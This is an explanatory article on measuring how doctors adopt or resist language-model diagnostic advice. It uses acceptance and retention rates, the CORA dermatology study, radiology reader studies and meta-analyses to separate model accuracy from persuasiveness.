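A needless scan is hard to recognize as a mistake afterwards, because a normal result may reassure everyone. The Irish experts considered 47 of the 143 brain scans justified, whereas ChatGPT approved 69 and Gemini 72. The prompt may have encouraged the extra approvals, since it asked for the two most appropriate examinations and so discouraged the answer that the patient needed none.

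One request concerned a patient who had felt severely light-headed for five minutes and then recovered. The researchers counted ChatGPT as rejecting the CT scan, but it had recommended a brain MRI and an ultrasound of the neck arteries instead. A doctor could first ask ChatGPT whether the patient needs any imaging, and only then which kind. Potočnik and colleagues did not test whether asking in this order would reduce the number of scans.

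## Measuring accuracy and persuasiveness separately

A doctor can check a chatbot's advice about which scan to order against a guideline, but she usually has to judge a suggested diagnosis herself. How much the chatbot helps with a diagnosis depends on how often it is right and what she does when it disagrees with her. Comparing average accuracy with and without the chatbot combines both factors. To separate them, researchers can look at cases where the doctor and the chatbot disagree and one of them is right.

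### Two rates and a formula

The first rate, A, measures how often the reader adopts the correct answer when she is wrong at first and the model is right. The second rate, R, measures how often she keeps her answer when she is right at first and the model is wrong.

A reader who copies every suggestion scores 100% on A and 0% on R, and one who ignores the model scores the reverse. An ideal reader would score 100% on both. More persuasive advice raises A and lowers R, because readers follow it more often whether or not it is correct.

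Corrections come from the first group of cases and harmful reversals from the second, so the two rates give the approximate change in accuracy:

change in accuracy ≈ P(reader wrong, model right) × A − P(reader right, model wrong) × (1 − R)

Here P(reader wrong, model right) is the share of all cases in which the reader is wrong at first and the model is right. Suppose that happens in 20 of 100 cases, and in another 10 the reader is right at first and the model is wrong. If A is 60% and R is 70%, the reader makes 12 corrections and 3 harmful reversals, and her accuracy rises by 9 percentage points.

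The formula assumes that readers never abandon a correct answer when the model agrees with it, and never find the right answer when they and the model were both wrong. It also attributes every changed answer to the advice, although some readers would have changed their minds anyway. Using the formula to predict results elsewhere also means assuming that A and R stay the same when the model, cases and readers change. That is the weakest assumption, since readers may trust a model more or less as they learn how often it errs.

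### A test on skin diseases

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured both rates, though not in radiology, in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They built CORA, an assistant that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook and shows the passages it relied on with each answer. In the experiment, CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, which anyone can download.

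The 46 physicians, who all worked in dermatology, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. For each question, they first chose an answer alone. They then saw CORA's answer with up to five cited passages, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse.

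Some of the counts in the table come from subtracting figures that the paper reports.

| At first | Decisions | Physician right in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Physician and CORA both right | 473 | 467 |
| Physician wrong, CORA right | 171 | 110 |
| Physician right, CORA wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Both wrong | 44 | 0 |

A was therefore 110 of 171, or 64.3%, and R was 31 of 48, or 64.6%. Those 171 decisions made up 23.2% of the total and the 48 made up 6.5%, so the formula predicts a gain of 12.6 points. The actual gain was 11.8. The difference comes from six decisions in the top row, where CORA agreed with the physician's correct answer but the physician changed it. The cited passages may have raised doubts, or some of the changes may have been slips.

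The table also shows why the physicians did worse than CORA, which was right in 87.5% of the decisions. Readers beat a model only if they avoid more of its wrong answers than they reject of its right ones. These physicians kept 31 correct answers when CORA's suggestion was wrong, but they rejected 61 correct suggestions.

Those 61 cases accounted for most of the accuracy the physicians could still have gained, more than the 17 in which they adopted CORA's wrong answer. A patient might not see the two kinds of error as equal, though, because in the 17 cases the physician had the right answer and gave it up.

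### Citations as persuasion

The two rates changed greatly with the physician's opinion of the citations.

| Physician's view of the citations | A | R | A + R − 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 11.7 |
| None supports the answer | 34.0% (17 of 50) | 92.0% (23 of 25) | 26.0 |
| All decisions | 64.3% | 64.6% | 28.9 |

Physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a citation seemed to support a wrong one, and in 2 of the 25 cases where no citation did.

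The last column, which is not in the paper, measures how well the physicians told good advice from bad. It is the rate at which they followed correct advice minus the rate at which they followed wrong advice. A reader who copies everything scores zero, as does one who ignores everything, so persuasion alone cannot raise the score. By this measure, physicians were worse at telling good advice from bad when they thought a citation supported the answer.

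The figure for all decisions is higher than either of the other two because physicians' judgments of the citations helped separate correct advice from wrong advice. Among the suggestions in the table, physicians saw support for 71% of the correct ones and 48% of the wrong ones. In a separate analysis of 192 questions that three physicians had each rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them saw a supporting citation and 65.8% when they did not. Relying on the citations was therefore sensible on average, but it failed when a wrong answer came with a convincing passage.

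Chanda and colleagues think such passages often concern the right disease or drug but lack the fact needed to answer the question. In radiology, for example, a chatbot that suggests multiple sclerosis for the woman with the benign brain growth could cite a review stating that multiple sclerosis causes juxtacortical lesions. The statement is true and matches her scan, but it doesn't rule out the benign growth.

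The experiment cannot show that the citations caused the reversals, because nobody assigned supportive or unsupportive citations to the same answer. A physician who was unsure of her own choice may have been more likely both to see support in a passage and to change her mind. Physicians also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so they may already have decided that it was right. The answer key may also have been wrong or out of date for a few questions, so a passage could really support an answer that was marked wrong.

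The samples are also small, and the 95% confidence interval for the R of 34.8% runs from 17.2% to 52.6%. But the interval for the R of 92.0% starts at 79.2%, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Chanda and colleagues also cite an experiment in which citations increased non-experts' trust in a model's answers, even when the researchers had picked the citations at random.

The physicians in this study had to rate every passage, with the relevant sentences highlighted and the source's name hidden. A radiologist using a search-based chatbot would see citations presented differently. Perplexity gave the residents in Munich an average of 13 sources per response, and they did not have to open any. A radiologist might accept an answer because it cites a respected journal, without reading any of the article.

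### How accurate the model has to be

The formula can also show when advice starts to do more harm than good. Suppose readers are right in 70% of cases unaided, the model is right in a share m, and their errors are independent. The reader is then wrong and the model right in 0.3 × m of cases, and the reverse happens in 0.7 × (1 − m). The advice breaks even when

0.3 × m × A = 0.7 × (1 − m) × (1 − R)

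With the CORA study's rates, m is 56% for all decisions, 66% for answers that seemed to have a supporting citation, and 35% for answers that did not. The more persuasive the advice, the more accurate the model has to be before readers benefit from it.

The next table gives the change in the readers' accuracy, in percentage points, for models of different accuracy.

| Model's accuracy | Rates for all decisions | Citation seems supportive | No citation seems supportive |
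|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +1.7 | −4.4 | +3.9 |
| 80% | +10.5 | +9.3 | +7.0 |
| 90% | +14.9 | +16.2 | +8.6 |

Convincing citations are the best option with the strongest model but do harm with the weakest, so a developer who improves how a chatbot presents its answers may help the users of one model and hurt the users of another. If a single chatbot is right about nine in ten common diseases and six in ten rare ones, the same improvement may help its users with common diseases and hurt them with rare ones.

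Physicians and assistants rarely make errors independently, although it is convenient to assume they do. In the CORA study, the assistant was wrong in 20% of the decisions where the physician was wrong at first, and in 9% of those where the physician was right. For a given pair of accuracies, each shared error leaves one fewer mistake for the assistant to correct and one fewer right answer for it to overturn. Those are the two groups of cases in which advice can change the outcome, so the break-even point moves, and a study should count both groups directly instead of calculating them from averages.

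### Recording the first answer

Measuring A and R requires recording readers' judgments before they see the advice. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which each physician diagnosed five cases from their own knowledge before receiving any assistance.

However, readers who have recorded a diagnosis may be more reluctant to drop it, which would lower A and raise R. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but helped little afterwards. To test for this effect, researchers could add a group that sees the advice from the start. If its accuracy matches that of the others, recording an answer probably had little effect.

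The experiment also needs a group of readers who look at the case again without advice. Suppose 10% of readers who were initially wrong correct themselves on a second look, while 64% do so after correct advice. The advice then accounts for 54 of the 64 points. If 5% of readers who were initially right switch to a wrong answer on a second look, and 35% do so after wrong advice, the advice accounts for 30 of the 35 points. The CORA study had no such group, so some of its 110 corrections and 23 reversals may have come from reconsidering the question.

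### Crossing right and wrong with strong and weak

To separate accuracy from persuasiveness, researchers have to vary them independently. The simplest design pairs both a correct and a wrong diagnosis with either a strong or a weak rationale, which makes four versions of the advice for each case. Each reader sees only one randomly chosen version of a case.

A strong rationale helps readers recognize good advice if it raises A and leaves R unchanged, but it merely persuades them if it raises A and lowers R by the same amount. The studies in Seoul and Heidelberg could not clearly distinguish these effects, because the models' more plausible mistakes probably came with better arguments or citations.

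The strong and weak versions must contain the same facts about the patient, and experts not otherwise involved in the study should rate them beforehand. Both precautions would remove doubts that remain about the Seoul results.

Chanda and colleagues propose a similar design for citations, in which each correct or incorrect answer comes with passages that support it, passages that only match its topic, passages that contradict it, or no passages. Of the eight combinations, an incorrect answer with supporting passages will often be impossible to create honestly, since good sources seldom support a wrong answer.

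*AI Consilium* also calls for evaluating persuasiveness separately from clinical correctness, and its results show why. Eight models wrote 3,040 second opinions on difficult published cases, and one of the eight graded them all from 0 to 3, including its own. A doctor who judged the opinions only by the coherence of their reasoning would have found little to object to, since 90.4% received the top grade for it. But for the quality of the final conclusion, 62.8% of the grades were 0 or 1.

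### Enough wrong advice

R depends only on decisions in which the reader is right and the model is wrong, and an accurate model produces few of them. In the CORA study, 48 of 736 decisions were of this kind. To estimate an R of about 65% to within 10 points either way, researchers need roughly 90 such decisions, all independent. If readers are right 70% of the time, that takes about 260 decisions in total when half of the advice is wrong, and about 1,300 when only 10% is wrong.

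Planting more errors saves effort but makes the experiment less realistic, because readers who keep catching mistakes may become suspicious. Researchers can address this by giving one group advice that is wrong half of the time and another group advice that is wrong about as often as a real chatbot's. The first group provides a precise estimate of R, and the second shows whether R falls when errors are rare. The second estimate will be rough, but precise enough to detect a large drop.

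A study that tests only a few wrong suggestions cannot make up for it by adding readers. If 20 readers each judge the same five wrong diagnoses, the study collects 100 responses, but responses to the same diagnosis tend to be similar because some wrong diagnoses are much more convincing than others. If the correlation between two readers' responses to the same diagnosis is 0.3, the 100 responses carry about as much information as 15 independent ones. Doubling the number of readers to 40 raises that only to about 16, while keeping 20 readers and doubling the number of wrong diagnoses to ten raises it to about 30.

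In *Consensus-Level and Cluster-Adjusted Evaluation of a Large Language Model for Diagnostic Extraction*, an analysis of musculoskeletal radiology reports, diagnostic results varied mostly from case to case. The paper therefore also concludes that future studies will probably gain more from adding cases than from adding readers.

The statistics should therefore treat both the readers and the cases as samples from larger populations. If an analysis allows only for differences between readers, its results generalize to other readers only on the same cases. Siepmann and colleagues allowed only for differences between readers, as do the confidence intervals for A and R in the CORA study. Spitzer and colleagues allowed for differences between readers and between cases in one of their checks, and the result held.

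### New cases and blind scoring

If the model has memorized some of the cases, readers will see wrong advice less often than they would with new patients, and the model's rationales may also be unusually good. Hospitals can avoid this problem by testing with their own unpublished scans.

Published cases are usable if they are recent enough, but a case may have appeared online before its journal publication date. For a separate test of CORA without human readers, Chanda and colleagues collected 1,372 case reports dated 2025 or later and discarded 96 because a preprint or early online version had appeared before 2025. They did not use these cases with the physicians, whose questions came from public exam collections.

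Grading free-text diagnoses also requires judgement. Spitzer and colleagues counted "metabolic toxicity" as wrong for a patient with manganese poisoning because it left out the cause, although counting such partial answers as right produced similar findings. In Aachen, Siepmann and colleagues accepted "peripheral artery disease" for a narrowing of a particular thigh artery but rejected "tuberculosis" for miliary tuberculosis, a form that spreads through the body.

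Either rule is defensible, but a scorer who knows which readers had the chatbot may apply it more generously to one group. In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, the physicians who scored the answers did not know what kind of help each participant had received, and a senior colleague settled their disagreements.

The same trial measured how closely physicians' confidence matched their results. It scored each answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong, converted the physician's confidence to a scale from 0 to 1, and averaged the absolute differences. This measure can reward overconfidence. A physician who is right 80% of the time and always states a confidence of 0.8 has an average error of 0.32. If she always claimed to be certain, her error would fall to 0.20. Averaging the squared differences fixes the problem, because her error is then 0.16 when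 she states 0.8 and 0.20 when she claims certainty.

### Describing the model

Readers of a study also need to know exactly what produced the advice. *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports* (Park, Suh and colleagues, 2025) presents an eight-part checklist called MI-CLEAR-LLM. Researchers who follow it report which model they used, how they accessed it, what data they gave it and whether they adapted it. They also report how they developed the prompts, how they submitted them, how they handled randomness in the answers, and whether the model could have seen the test cases before.

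Small details of how a chatbot is queried can change its answers. A website that offers "gpt-4o" may not show which of several versions it is running, so the checklist includes the date of each query. In a normal chat, earlier questions influence later answers, so researchers should state whether they started a new conversation for each case. In one radiology study, replacing "Calculate" with "Determine" in a request for a liver-lesion category produced substantially different answers.

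The checklist covers studies of a model's accuracy, not of its effect on doctors. Researchers running a reader study would also have to publish the advice that readers saw, with its rationale, and the counts behind A and R. Others could then test whether a high R came from careful readers or from implausible mistakes in the advice.

### The radiology studies side by side

The table compares the main experiments in which radiologists or residents worked with a language model.

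| Study | First answer recorded before the advice | Control for a second look | Source of wrong advice | How much advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siepmann and colleagues, Aachen | Yes, about six days earlier | No | Model's own errors | Not counted |
| Kim and colleagues, Munich | No | Not needed, each case read once | Model's own errors | Diagnosis missing in 40 of 113 readings |
| Schramm and colleagues, Munich | Yes | No | Model's own errors | About 16–37% of lists, depending on the reader's description |
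| *Impact of Large Language Model Assistance on Radiologists’ Diagnostic Performance*, South Korea | Yes | No | Model's own errors | 15% of lists |
| Spitzer and colleagues, United States | No, separate groups | Not needed, each case read once | Model's own errors | 4 to 7 of 20 cases |
| Seoul chest imaging study | Yes, in an earlier session | No | Errors of two models | 24 and 73 of 100 cases |
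| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, Ankara | No | Not needed, each case read once | Planted | Half |
| Wang and colleagues, brain MRI reports | Yes, six weeks earlier | No | Model's own errors | About 13% in the full set of reports |
| Kanemaru and colleagues, CT protocols | In about half of the readings | Order alternated | Model's own errors | 62 of 800 first suggestions |

None of these studies has all the features of a sound design. Most of those that recorded a first answer had no control for the second look, while studies that avoided a second look could not count individual changes. Kanemaru's team came closest to having both a first answer and a control, but their model gave no reasons. The Seoul team collected by far the most responses to wrong diagnoses. No team assigned strong and weak rationales to the same diagnosis.

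Across the studies, language models helped readers more often than they hurt them. Wherever researchers counted individual changes, corrections outnumbered harmful reversals, by about three to one in Aachen and among Kanemaru's residents, about four to one in the brain MRI reports, and nearly five to one in the CORA study. These ratios are a poor measure of how well readers resisted bad advice, because a more accurate model raises the ratio even if readers behave the same way.

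They also agree that less experienced readers usually gain more, but differ on whether experts use the advice less well. The formula suggests that much of the pattern could arise even if all readers responded to advice in the same way. The next table applies the dermatologists' A and R to the three groups in Schramm's study. It uses each group's unaided accuracy and the midpoint of the three models' accuracy with that group's descriptions, and it assumes that errors are independent.

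| Readers in Munich | Predicted gain in points | Actual gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Neurology and neurosurgery residents | 18.5 | 19.4 |
| Radiology residents | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| Neuroradiologists | 3.3 | 4.4 |

The predictions match the results partly by luck. The errors of readers and models were almost certainly related, which would lower the predictions. The Munich readers could also submit three diagnoses, so they could often add a suggestion without giving up their own. But the calculation reproduces the steep fall in benefit even though it uses the same A and R for everyone, so a smaller gain among experts is poor evidence that they distrust good advice.

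The findings on behavior also conflict. Planted errors barely affected the senior residents in Ankara, whereas the wrong first entries on GPT-4's lists misled many of the experienced radiologists in Spitzer's experiment. Confidence rose with the chatbot in Aachen but not in the first Munich study. Written reasons were associated with better decisions in Spitzer's experiment and with more acceptance of mistakes in Seoul. To settle these disagreements, researchers would need A and R for each group and each kind of advice, but most of the papers don't include them.

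### Pooling the trials

Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues (2025) combined the results of 15 studies into one estimate in their meta-analysis, *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy*. The studies covered 498 physicians and 7,274 case evaluations, including some from radiology. Physicians with a language model did better than those without one, by a Hedges' g of 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.29).

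Hedges' g expresses the difference in standard deviations, so studies with different scoring systems can be combined. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.20 means the average assisted physician scores higher than about 58% of unaided ones, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The benefit is small but fairly certain, although its size varied substantially between studies.

*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) was less certain, mainly because it had less data to pool. The review found ten eligible peer-reviewed studies up to June 2025, but could combine only two for diagnostic accuracy. Doctors with a model were 1.59 times as likely to be right as those without one, with a confidence interval from 0.08 to 32.74. A doctor who is right half the time can at most double that accuracy, so two studies were too few to give a useful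 estimate.

Two other studies in the review used combined scores for diagnosis and management, which rose by an average of 4.9 percentage points with a model (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 9.1). The review's prediction interval, the range in which the effect in a new setting would probably fall, runs from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41.

The formula suggests that results would vary widely even with far more data. In the earlier example, raising the model's accuracy from 60% to 90% increased the gain from under 2 points to nearly 15, with the same readers and the same A and R. A hospital therefore can't predict its own gain from an average across studies with different models, readers and cases. The average also doesn't show how many correct diagnoses the doctors abandoned.

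Eauchai, Otálora González and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multimodal Vision-Language Models Enhance the Medical Diagnostic Process?*, likewise conclude that physicians diagnosed more accurately with help from models that accept images. They found conflicting evidence on how well these models diagnose on their own.

Doctors who use a model usually outperform doctors who don't, but they do not necessarily outperform the model alone. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the custom GPT-4 alone scored 90%, compared with 82% or 85% for physicians who used it and 75% for those with conventional resources. The differences between the assisted physicians and the system were not statistically significant. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* summarizes a much larger review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which covered 106 experiments in medicine and other fields. People with AI help outperformed people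 alone in 85% of the studies, but on average they did slightly worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better.
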